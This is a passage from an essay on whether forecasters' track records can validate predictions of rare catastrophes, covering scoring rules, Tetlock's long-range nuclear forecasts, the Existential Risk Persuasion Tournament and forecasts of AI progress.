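These figures assume that the difference in scores follows a bell curve, which is only roughly true when few events happen. We should expect only five or six events in 1,100 questions with an average probability of 0.5%. Allowing for the lopsided distribution raises the number of questions to about 1,400, with about seven events. Nobody knows the true probabilities in practice, but an organiser could get much of the benefit by choosing questions to which at least one of the forecasters gives a very low probability.

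G's error is also mild on most of these questions. Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about people who overestimate rare risks by orders of magnitude, and they are easier to detect. Suppose someone forecasts 1% on each of 300 independent questions where the true probability is one in a million. Almost certainly none of the events happens, and a rival who forecast one in a million finishes about 3 points ahead on the logarithmic score. The difference between two logarithmic scores is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, so a 3-point lead means the outcomes were e³, or about 20, times as probable under the rival's forecasts as under the first person's.

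### The shortage of suitable questions

So scoring can detect large overestimates in principle. It is harder to find 300 or 1,400 questions that are independent of each other and resemble the catastrophe. Asking whether each of 300 banks will fail this year wouldn't work, because one financial crisis could bring down many of them together. In a calm year all 300 forecasts would look too high, but the results would be closer to one observation than to 300.

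We could ask about catastrophes themselves, but with ten independent kinds and one question about each per year, 300 questions would take 30 years and 1,400 would take 140. We would also need more questions as the probabilities shrink. To detect a forecaster who never goes below 0.1%, rather than 1%, we would need about 14,000 questions with true probabilities below 0.1%.

Forecasters can be scored on many easier questions, but good scores may not tell us much about their skill at forecasting rare catastrophes. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. We would not believe this, because success at predicting elections doesn't suggest skill at predicting alien landings. A forecaster's habits do carry over to some extent. Someone whose 1% forecasts come true 1% of the time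 in politics, finance and public health probably takes small probabilities seriously. That is a reason to listen when they give 1% to something new, but a weak one if the new question depends on facts that none of the old ones did.

Scoring more ordinary questions doesn't help reveal skill at rare ones. *Do more observations bring more information in rare events?* (2025) reports simulations in which the sample grew but the number of rare events stayed fixed. Two common statistical tests detected a real relationship only 50% to 60% of the time, however large the sample became. *Comparing tail forecasts* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about forecasts of extreme financial losses, where the effective sample size is the number of times the loss exceeds the extreme level.

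That paper also cites simulations in which standard tests sometimes favoured the less cautious of two forecasts even though it was worse. A short record could mislead in the same way. Suppose the true probability is 1% on each of 50 questions, and one forecaster says 1% while another says 0.1%. There is a 61% chance that none of the events happens, in which case the second forecaster scores better despite being wrong by a factor of ten. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that long records are needed to expose exaggeration, but a short record is also likely to favour forecasters who underestimate the danger.

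### Scoring only after disasters

Because disasters are rare, people tend to judge forecasters by whether they predicted the last one. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) show in *Forecaster's Dilemma* that this is a mistake, because forecasters who are judged only on disasters do best by always predicting disaster.

Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, and one forecaster always says 1% while another always says 90%. In a year when the disaster happens, the second forecaster looks much better, with a Brier score of 0.01 compared with 0.98 for the first (lower is better). But over a century with one disaster, the second forecaster's scores add up to about 80 and the first's to about 1.

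Lerch and colleagues compared three simulated forecasters over 10,000 cases. The forecasters had to predict the size of a quantity rather than answer a yes-or-no question, and the quantity depended partly on a signal and partly on noise. The "perfect" forecaster knows the signal and makes the best possible use of it. The "extremist" knows it too but always adds 2.5 times the quantity's standard deviation to the forecast. The third forecaster ignores the signal and gives the quantity's long-run distribution every time.

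| Forecaster | Average error, all cases | Average error, largest 5% of outcomes only | Weighted score for large outcomes (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 | 0.164 |
| Ignores the signal | 0.80 | 2.04 | 0.204 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 | 2.205 |

The extremist has by far the largest error overall but the smallest on the largest outcomes. This reversal happens when the signal is weak compared with the noise. When the signal is strong, the perfect forecaster predicts most of the extreme outcomes, and the extremist has a larger error on those too. Catastrophes are presumably closer to the weak-signal case, so the danger of crediting the wrong people is serious. Blaming people for a miss can be just as unfair. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists of manslaughter for not warning the public of the L'Aquila earthquake, though the country's supreme court acquitted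 them three years later.

The last column of the table shows the remedy, a weighted proper scoring rule. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters can expect their best score by stating what they believe. Ignoring the quiet cases destroys this property, so the weighted rule includes them. When the outcome is above a chosen threshold, the score depends on the probability the forecaster gave to an outcome of that size. When it is below, the score depends on the total probability the forecaster gave to staying below the threshold. The extremist therefore gets a worse score for every false alarm, and the perfect forecaster again scores better than the extremist.

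Weighted scoring rules correct the incentive, but they can't supply evidence that the record lacks. In most of their tests, Lerch and colleagues found that weighted rules were no better than ordinary ones at telling a good forecast from a bad one, and the plain logarithmic score was often better. A simpler precaution is to select past forecasts by the probability they gave instead of by outcome, which makes the test fair because it includes false alarms. For example, we can collect every forecast that gave a disaster a chance of 20% or more and count how many of those disasters happened.

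Scores have a further weakness when forecasters assign probabilities to a range of possible sizes, such as death tolls in the next pandemic. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, proved that no proper scoring rule reliably separates forecasts with different tails. If two forecasts differ only on outcomes with a one-in-a-million chance, their expected scores will be almost the same, even if only one has a fat tail. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) considers whether using several scoring rules together could avoid the problem, but its results give further reason to doubt that scores can assess tails. A good score for forecasting ordinary epidemics is therefore little evidence that a forecaster has the right odds for one that kills a billion people.

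### People who called the extreme outcome

Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, tested whether people who correctly predict extreme outcomes are good forecasters in general. They used a *Wall Street Journal* survey in which about 50 economists predict figures such as unemployment and inflation every six months. From the surveys of July 2002 to July 2005, they selected outcomes at least 20% above or below the average prediction and checked which economists had predicted them.

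The economists with a better record on these extreme outcomes had a worse record overall. The one with the highest number and proportion of correct extreme forecasts had "by far, the worst forecasting record." Keohane (2011), in *That guy who called the big one?*, describes how Sung Won Sohn took first place for 2005 after raising his inflation forecast, which he did after visiting a company that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. In the two previous rankings, Sohn had come 43rd and 49th out of 55.

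People who make many bold predictions will get more of the extreme outcomes right and more of everything else wrong. Denrell and Fang derived this from a formal model and found the same pattern in two laboratory experiments. A correct call can therefore be weak evidence of skill. Suppose that of 100 commentators, 10 are careful and would foresee a given crash 30% of the time, 30 predict a crash every year, and 60 never predict one. When a crash comes, 3 careful commentators and the 30 who predict one every year have called it. Someone who called it has a 9% chance of being careful, slightly less than the 10% chance for a commentator picked at random.

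The economic data are thin. A critic at Daily Speculations reports a correlation of 0.53 between success on extreme outcomes and average error, but objects that three years is a short sample and that the measure itself tends to produce such a correlation. The second objection is partly fair, but it is close to Denrell and Fang's own point that boldness produces both the hits and the errors. A more important limit is that inflation 20% away from the consensus is not a catastrophe. The study is a good reason to check the rest of a person's record, but it doesn't justify assuming that everyone with an alarming view has a bad one.

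The economist Nouriel Roubini correctly warned in 2006 of a housing bust and a deep recession. Keohane lists some of his later predictions, including that the S&P 500 share index would fall below 600 in 2009. It ended the year above 1,115. These misses don't erase the earlier success, but we would need all his predictions to judge his skill, because a few selected ones are no better as a sample than the one that made him famous.

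### Luck among many forecasters

Even without permanent pessimists, a large enough crowd will contain somebody who was right. If 300 people each make a different, independent prediction with a 1% chance of coming true, there is a 95% chance that at least one of them will be right. That person's success is much weaker evidence of skill than it would be if we had picked them beforehand.

A second success is more impressive, but only if we know how many attempts there were. If each of the 300 makes one prediction in each of two successive years, the chance that any of them gets both right by luck is about 3%. If each makes 20 such predictions, about five will have at least two successes by luck. Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky* quotes Denrell as saying that even two successful bold predictions are more likely a fluke. This may well be true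 of pundits who predict constantly, but not of everyone.

The problem also affects tournaments that score every answer. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) simulated a contest between 300 forecasters on 100 questions. Their typical errors were spread evenly from zero to 30 percentage points. The winner was most often around the 100th most accurate forecaster, and the very best forecasters never won. But when only two people compete, a forecaster with a typical error of 10 points beats one with a typical error of 15 about three times in four.

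This happens because the best forecasters all give nearly the same answers and get nearly the same score. The less accurate ones scatter around the truth, and there are so many of them that a few happen to err toward what actually occurs. When Aldous made all the forecasters worse, with typical errors from 15 to 45 points, the winner was usually one of the better ones, though not reliably one of the very best. He also cautions that he modeled people's errors as independent, but real forecasters work from the same evidence and often err in the same direction.

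MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, roughly estimates how many questions it takes for skill to show. On questions with a true probability of 50%, a forecaster who is always off by 10 points has a 16% chance of beating a perfect one over 100 questions, and a 2% chance over 400. MacKay won his mathematics department's contest for the 2010 football World Cup by a margin of 0.002 on the Brier score. He reckons he would have needed a margin of about 0.02 to be confident that it wasn't luck.

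The usual way to separate skill from luck is to pick the forecasters who scored best and score them again on new questions, since only skill should persist. This works well for elections and oil prices, where there are new questions every month. But someone who becomes known for predicting one catastrophe may never have a second one to be tested on.

### Does the logarithmic score push forecasts up?

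Narayanan and Kapoor argue that logarithmic scoring gives forecasters who are unsure about a rare risk a reason to state the higher end of their range, because the penalty for a 0% forecast is infinite if the event happens, while the penalty for overestimating is tiny. If so, the scoring system would inflate forecasts of catastrophe.

For forecasts above zero, overestimating a rare risk can bring a larger expected penalty than underestimating it by the same factor. If the true probability is 0.1%, someone who says 1% loses an average of 0.0067 a question compared with someone who says 0.1%, while someone who says 0.01% loses only 0.0014. The tenfold overestimate is therefore penalized nearly five times as much as the tenfold underestimate. An underestimate would have to be wrong by a factor of more than about 2,000 to be penalized more than that overestimate. But the person who said 1% loses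 a little on almost every question, while the person who said 0.01% loses a lot on the one question in a thousand where the event happens.

A forecaster who dreads a single humiliating miss will report a somewhat higher probability than they believe, while one who wants to rank first this year will report a somewhat lower one, because the event probably won't happen this year. The logarithmic score rewards neither adjustment over the long run, because it is proper.

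Narayanan and Kapoor give a better version of the argument in a footnote. Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.001%, 0.1% or 10%. The middle value is 0.1%, but the forecast with the best expected score is the average, 3.4%. Given what the forecaster believes, the average is the right estimate of the event's probability and not an exaggeration, though many people would say the forecaster's real belief is nearer to 0.1%. It can still mislead readers who don't know that almost all of it comes from the possibility that the risk is 10%.

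Organisers can also choose a score that penalises false alarms more visibly. MacKay describes one, also proper, for earthquake forecasters. They receive a payment of 1 − q for each forecast, where q is the stated probability, and lose −ln q if an earthquake happens. Raising the forecast from one in a million to one in ten reduces each payment by almost a tenth, but it also reduces the loss if an earthquake happens from 13.8 to 2.3. However, forecasters incur this loss only after the event, so forecasters of human extinction would never pay it.

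### Rewarding forecasters for predicting each other

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to reward forecasts that nobody can check. Organisers recruit people with good track records, split them into two separate groups, and pay each person according to how close their answer is to the other group's median. If everyone expects the others to work hard and reach an accurate answer, the best way to match them is to do the same.

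A weakness of scoring forecasters on how closely they match each other is that any shared answer can win. Karger and colleagues imagine three people, Anna, Bob and Charlie, forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. A lazy guess is zero, a quick web search gives 100 million, and serious modelling leads to 500 million. If all three say zero, none of them gains by changing. But if Bob and Charlie know that at least one person in the contest always works hard, and everyone expects hard work to lead to the same answer, they have to work hard too. It is doubtful that forecasters would expect this kind of agreement about extinction, because able people who have studied the question for years still disagree widely.

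In an experiment by Karger and colleagues, rewarding people for matching a panel of superforecasters, who are selected for high accuracy in short-run tournaments, worked about as well as rewarding accuracy directly. The 1,284 participants forecast ten quantities, such as Covid cases, oil prices and the weather, about four weeks ahead. One group was offered prizes for Brier accuracy, a second was offered prizes for matching the panel, and a third had no incentive to be accurate. The median errors of the first two groups were nearly the same, at 0.53 and 0.52 standard deviations below the third group's average error, while the third group's median was 0.34 below it. On a second measure, which used the whole range of each forecast, the group matching the panel did slightly worse than the Brier group.

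This shows that people will try hard to predict what good forecasters think, but not that a group can stay accurate without any check against the facts, because the superforecasters whose answers they were predicting had been told that they would be scored on real outcomes. In a second study, two teams of a dozen strong forecasters estimated how 13 possible policies would affect American deaths from Covid. The teams converged, and Karger and colleagues think that their recommendations look sensible in hindsight, but nobody can observe what would have happened under policies that the country didn't adopt.

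Reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting another group's median forecast, can give them a reason to make an effort now on a catastrophe question that will not resolve for decades. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, by Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, recommends it as a supplement to ordinary accuracy scores. Reciprocal scoring can't replace the outcome as a check, because forecasters who share the other group's bias will score well by predicting it. Someone who privately puts the risk at 10% but expects the other group's median to be 1% scores best by answering 1%. Karger and colleagues reply that good track records make a biased median unlikely, but this assumes that accuracy on ordinary questions carries over to the catastrophe.

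Narayanan and Kapoor add that once a tournament publishes its medians, later participants can easily aim for them. Their forecasts may then cluster more tightly even if nobody has learned more about the risk.

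## Are accurate short-run forecasters also better on the long run?

A good short-run record would strongly support a catastrophic forecast if people who forecast well over months also forecast well over decades. To test this, we need long-range forecasts that are old enough to grade. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) searched for forecasts made at least ten years ahead and concluded that it is difficult to learn much from the ones that exist.

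### Grading old predictions

Many of the forecasts are hard to check because they are too vague. In 1964 forecasters wrote that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", and it isn't clear whether a computer that beats people at chess but can do nothing else would count. Precise forecasts can be hard to check too. A 1967 forecast said that about 232 million people in the United States would be 14 or older in 2000. Two sources for the true figure disagreed substantially, and one counted only people 15 or older.

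The forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, so nobody can measure their calibration. The studies usually lacked a baseline, such as extending the past trend, to show how hard the questions were. The forecasters also had little reason to try hard. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody involved in even the best-known studies ever went back to check the forecasts.

With records this poor, two people can study futurists and come to opposite conclusions. In June 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, published *The Track Record of Futurists Seems … Fine*. He had asked the consultancy Arb Research to grade the predictions of the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose these writers because they had probably thought about technology with some care and had not become famous for being right. He found their record mediocre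 but not hopeless, and admitted that no clear benchmark separates a fine record from a bad one.

The programmer Dan Luu was much harsher that September. He started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, to avoid choosing the names himself, and found that all of them had done badly. He scored the physicist Michio Kaku at 3% and the inventor Ray Kurzweil at 7%, though Kurzweil puts his own accuracy at 86%. The volunteers who graded Kurzweil's predictions for *Assessing Kurzweil* were more generous than Luu, but they found slightly more than a tenth of the predictions impossible to decide. The post argues that even 30% would be far better than chance, because the predictions were not yes-or-no questions.

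Much of this dispute is about what counts as a good score. In Luu's grading, the economist Bryan Caplan gets 100%, mostly by making very conservative bets against other people's bad predictions. Kurzweil tried to predict much less likely things, so we can't compare their scores without some measure of how difficult the predictions were.

Luu's observations about method are more useful. The poor predictors tended to apply one big idea, such as exponential progress, to every subject and rarely examined their past mistakes. The better predictors knew their subjects deeply. But Luu picked the better ones from memory, which he admits could have biased the comparison. Neither he nor Karnofsky compared the same people's accuracy on short-run and long-run forecasts.

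### Forecasts scored after 25 years

The best evidence of that kind comes from questions Philip Tetlock asked experts in 1988 and 1997. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored the answers after the last 25-year forecasts came due in 2022.

In both years, forecasters considered 20 countries, plus terrorist and other non-state groups. They estimated the chance that each would declare itself a nuclear power, backed by a verified test, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they did the same for 40 possible border changes and secessions. Tetlock picked slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance. He avoided questions that were impossible, such as who would be the American president in 25 years, or too easy, such as whether Iceland would build a bomb.

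Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Four of the first group and eleven of the second were specialists in nuclear weapons or their spread, and nine of the 1997 group were specialists in border disputes. The others were well-educated generalists. Three countries on the list went on to declare and test nuclear weapons: India and Pakistan in 1998, and North Korea in 2006. These were the average 25-year forecasts for some of the countries:

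| Country | Specialists | Generalists | Went nuclear within 25 years? |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 75% | 54% | Yes |
| North Korea | 72% | 52% | Yes |
| Pakistan | 71% | 51% | Yes |
| Iran | 52% | 46% | No |
| Iraq | 37% | 49% | No |
| Saudi Arabia | 6% | 14% | No |
| South Korea | 5% | 10% | No |
| Taiwan | 1% | 7% | No |

The specialists gave higher probabilities to the countries that acquired nuclear weapons and lower ones to most of the others. Their Brier score for the 25-year forecasts was about 0.05 (lower is better), compared with 0.12 for answering 0% every time. Over all three periods, the specialists averaged 0.034 and the generalists 0.057.

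In a reply to commentators, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), Tetlock and colleagues also measured how well each group distinguished countries that went nuclear from those that didn't. The score is the chance that a country of the first kind got a higher forecast than one of the second, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The specialists scored 0.98 at five years and 0.97 at 25, while the generalists fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On this subject, the group that was more accurate at five years was also more accurate at 25, and its accuracy fell less.

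Specialists had no such advantage on borders. Their average Brier score was 0.097, slightly worse than the generalists' 0.092, and both groups' ability to tell changes from non-changes fell from 0.86 at five years to about 0.75 at 25 years. Daniel Treisman, a commentator, suggested that expertise helps when the causes are regular enough to learn but not so obvious that everyone knows them. A country needs certain technology and a strong motive to build a bomb, and specialists know what to look for. Borders change for too many reasons for specialists to learn a regular pattern. Tetlock and colleagues find this explanation convincing. If it is right, expertise should help least with catastrophes whose causes nobody has observed.

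Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge the study's weaknesses. The samples were small, the forecasters spent about a minute on each country, and they could answer only in steps of 10 percentage points, so 65% of all answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues also admit that critics could say the study got its result by "posing easy questions in a placid period of history."

The small number of independent outcomes is an even bigger problem. The statistical test that separated specialists from generalists used 126 data points, but these came from 23 candidates, most counted up to six times, and only three candidates changed status. Both groups gave their three highest averages in the table to the right three countries. Someone who knew only that the first five countries in the table were the serious candidates would have had a one in ten chance of guessing the right three. The specialists' knowledge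 showed mainly in their greater confidence, and with only three events it is hard to tell whether that confidence was justified or they were lucky.

### The same people on nuclear war

In 1997 Tetlock also asked how likely it was that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. This question is the only part of the study about a catastrophe.

| Period from 1997 | Specialists | Generalists |
|---|---|---|
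| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

There was no nuclear war, so the specialists, who had given it lower probabilities, scored better. But the specialists put the chance of 25 years without one at 89% and the generalists put it at 82%, a likelihood ratio of only 1.09. If there had been a nuclear war in the first decade, the specialists' Brier score would have been 0.85 and the generalists' 0.73, and the generalists would have looked like the better judges. Tetlock and colleagues point out that this can happen to any group of good forecasters who think a disaster is less likely than other people do.

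Trusting the specialists because of their record on proliferation makes almost no difference to the long-run forecast, because the two groups gave nearly the same numbers for 50 and 100 years. This agreement may come partly from a mistake about how risk accumulates. At a constant rate, the specialists' 11% over 25 years compounds to 37% over a century, close to their answer of 40%. The generalists' 18% compounds to 55%, well above their answer of 42%.

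Forecasters' views on deterrence mattered more. Those who considered it fragile gave much higher chances of nuclear war, with a correlation of about 0.77 for the hundred-year forecasts, but this view was uncorrelated with their forecasts of proliferation. So the proliferation questions, where some skill could be measured, did not test the belief behind the forecasts of war.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

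A larger test began in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October they answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, some due within a few years and others as late as 2100. The institute designed the four-stage tournament to reward both accuracy and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

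By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant.

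Two simple methods, assuming no change and extending the current trend, did at least as well as the individual participants. They did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change method and no evidence that it beat the trend method.

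Some of the errors were large. The participants expected too much of climate technology. Superforecasters' median forecast for direct capture of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 was 0.32 million tonnes, the experts' was 0.60 million, and the real figure was 0.01 million. They expected too little of AI, as the probabilities they gave to what happened show:

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
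|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

All four results depended on language models improving faster than expected, so they are not independent. If we treat them as a single surprise, it was only between 2 and 4 times as probable on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. If the four questions were independent, we could multiply their ratios to get about 65, which would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI better.

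### What the missing correlation means

The institute had hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge between people who disagreed about long-run risks. Superforecasters, for example, gave far lower chances of human extinction from AI than experts did. But the correlations between short-run accuracy and views on the long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

With 169 people, a measured correlation of zero has a margin of error of about 0.15 either way. This rules out a strong relationship between the scores and the views, but not a moderate one between real skill and the views, because 38 questions measure skill imprecisely. If only 30% of the variation in scores came from lasting skill and the rest from luck, a true correlation of 0.25 would appear as 0.25 × √0.3, or 0.14, which is within that margin of error. The participants were also all fairly capable,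 and a narrow range of ability makes its effects harder to see.

A bigger sample would not fix another problem. Nobody knows yet how accurate people's long-run opinions are, so the institute compared short-run accuracy with the opinions themselves. Suppose the true risk of some catastrophe is 3%, the best short-run forecasters all say roughly 3%, and the worst give answers scattered evenly from far below to far above it. Skill would carry over perfectly well to the long run, yet the correlation between short-run accuracy and the stated risk would be zero. The skill would show up as closer agreement among the accurate forecasters, not as a higher or lower average.

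The result means that neither side can cite the tournament's most accurate forecasters in its support. Anyone who dismisses a high or low estimate of extinction risk because "the good forecasters disagree" needs other evidence. The result doesn't show, however, that short-run skill is useless over the long run.

The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. The institute will then be able to check whether people who did well over three years also did well over eight.

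### Why good general records have misled about AI

Strong forecasters had also underestimated AI before the tournament. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recounts an experiment by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who collected forecasts of AI test scores between 2021 and 2023. Both superforecasters and AI experts expected slower progress than occurred, and on some tests the actual score was in the far upper tail of their forecasts.

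Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found the same pattern over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated the pace of progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems.

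Todd writes about AI and argued in 2025 that progress would be fast, so he has some stake in this conclusion. But he also grades his own forecasts strictly. He had forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September. He had given AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium-type problem by the end of 2027. However, he and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment.

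A less distinguished group did better in some ways. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, graded the forecasts that 421 survey respondents had made for the end of 2025. Most had found the survey through a newsletter or social media, and those with professional or academic experience of AI were mostly early in their careers.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
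| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is the human baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

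They were close on two of the five tests, too high on one and too low on the other two. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise, from "medium" to "high", its own rating of how much its models could help someone make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. OpenAI did raise it. The forecasts covered a single year and the survey told people the current scores, so the task was easier than the tournament's in 2022. Still, the results show that forecasters don't always underestimate AI progress.

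Half of this group expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would lead to something extremely bad, such as extinction. The group's good forecasting scores don't favour the 2030 date, because the people who expected such machines by then scored about the same as those who expected them later. The scores are also weak evidence for the group's views on extremely bad outcomes, because someone can predict next year's test scores accurately and still be wrong about what those results will lead to.

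### One surprise or a poor method?

In November 2026, the blog Astral Codex Ten described two explanations for the misses, drawing on conversations with researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute. The first is that nothing is wrong with the forecasters. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will be wrong on 5% of their 95% forecasts, and because all AI abilities tend to improve together, these failures cluster. The misses since 2022 would then be one piece of bad luck, and future errors should be as likely to go the other way.

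Good forecasters generally start from a base rate and adjust it a little for present circumstances, but this method may not suit AI. People may do better there by trusting a general theory, such as the scaling laws, which describe how models improve as developers use more computing power and data. If so, AI would be an exception to Luu's finding that people with one big idea predict badly.

Suppose a calibrated forecaster has a 10% chance of being this badly surprised by AI's progress in any one period. If all the misses came from one surprise, the chance of them was 10%. If Steinhardt's experiment, the tournament and the forecasts of 2025 and 2026 were three independent surprises, the chance was 0.1%. The actual chance is probably between the two, since the periods overlap and the same companies drove the progress in all of them.

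The timing somewhat favours the second explanation. Forecasters in 2025 knew how much their predecessors had underestimated AI, and they started from the level it had reached by then, so the earlier surprise alone could not make them wrong again. In the summer of 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten, top human and AI forecasters still gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year.

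Todd's account of his own errors suggests that the problem may have been how he used base rates, rather than base rates in general. AI had begun improving faster in 2024, and he didn't know whether this would last, so he often forecast a point halfway between the old trend and the new one. The new trend continued. He also treated a rise in test scores from 10% to 12% as equivalent to one from 2% to 4%, when on the curve AI was following, the equivalent rise was from 10% to 20%. He says that his forecasts improved after he corrected both mistakes. If he is right, base rates can work in AI for people who choose the right period of the past, though the right period is easier to identify in hindsight.

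A good record in geopolitical forecasting has been a poor predictor of who would be right about AI's abilities. How much this should affect forecasts of AI catastrophe depends on the reasons behind them. A superforecaster who gave a low probability because they expected slow progress should raise it. Test scores don't refute a superforecaster who expected rapid progress but thought people would keep control of the systems.

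### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems have become good forecasters. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater that searches the news and makes several separate forecasts of the same event. One AI agent reconciles these forecasts, and the result is then statistically corrected for known biases. The system matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, an ongoing test of questions about future events. A year later, Astral Codex Ten reported that the best systems equal or beat top humans on ordinary questions, and that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind them.

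Ordinary forecasting questions mostly cover short periods. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) objects that the ForecastBench questions resolved so far lean towards the shortest periods. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services and so has an interest here, but its objection also applies to most tests of human forecasters.

On some ForecastBench questions, the systems can see the current price in a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome, and could copy it. *The copier line* (2026) calculates that 437 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the price they were shown. Some of those entries presumably came from weaker models, but the result is a reason to check whether a system adds information of its own or mostly repeats the market price.

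Arguments about catastrophe need conditional forecasts, which give the chance of one event if another happens. About a year before Astral Codex Ten's report, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. The researchers think the systems are still behind the best superforecasters but expect them to improve gradually.

Even a correct conditional forecast may not show a government what effect an action would have. A nuclear war is much more likely than usual if leaders evacuate their cities, because they do that in a crisis. It doesn't follow that evacuation causes wars. To find out whether AI systems can tell if an action causes an outcome or only predicts it, the institute is testing them on Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens.

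AI forecasters have also underestimated AI progress, and there is no easy way to correct them. The institute's researchers told Astral Codex Ten that a model told to assume fast progress gives higher numbers for every question about AI, without working out what fast progress would imply. This matters for the Automated AI Risk Outlook, which uses AI models to forecast catastrophes as far ahead as 2100. The models' good results on short-run questions are some reason to take the Outlook's nearer forecasts seriously, but nobody has yet shown that they forecast well decades ahead, and the study of 25-year forecasts tested only people.

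Researchers could test AI's long-run forecasts without waiting if they could train a model only on text from before a certain date. A model with a 1997 cutoff, for example, could answer Tetlock's questions today, and researchers could score its 25-year forecasts immediately. They would have to keep every later fact out of the training text, and the smaller supply of old text might make the model a worse forecaster than current ones. They would also be scoring it against the same history as Tetlock's specialists, in which three countries on the list acquired the bomb and nobody used one.

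## If a forecast's early steps come true, how much does that support the rest?

A forecast of catastrophe usually comes with an account of how it would happen, and the first steps may come true decades before the last. Climate scientists predicted global warming before they could measure much of it, and in 2021 one writer on AI described agents much like today's. Early predictions like these test the theory or scenario behind a forecast, so they can be informative even where the forecaster's own record isn't.

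### What an early step changes

Suppose a forecast has two stages, and the harm can happen only if stage A happens first. Then:

P(harm) = P(A) × P(harm given A)

A forecast might say that A will happen and then lead to harm. Someone who puts P(A) at 20% and P(harm given A) at 25% gives the whole forecast a 5% chance, which rises to 25% once A happens. A sceptic who agrees on P(A) but puts P(harm given A) at 1% goes from 0.2% to 1%. Both estimates rise fivefold, but they still differ by a factor of 25, because A happening doesn't test whether A leads to harm, which is the step they disagree about.

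An early step can tell us more if a theory predicted it and the same theory implies the harm. Suppose we give a theory a 5% chance of being right. It gave A a 30% chance, its rivals gave A 10%, and A happens. The probability of the theory is now

0.05 × 0.30 ÷ (0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 13.6%

If the rivals had also given A a 30% chance, the theory would have stayed at 5%.

Now suppose that, once A has happened, the chance of harm is 50% if the theory is true and 2% if one of its rivals is. With the theory's probability at 13.6%, the overall chance of harm is 0.136 × 50% + 0.864 × 2%, or 8.5%. If the theory's probability had stayed at 5%, the chance of harm would be 4.4%, so the theory's better prediction of A nearly doubles the estimated risk. But if the chance of harm were also 2% under the theory, its better prediction of A would not change the estimate.

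### Predicting and fitting afterwards

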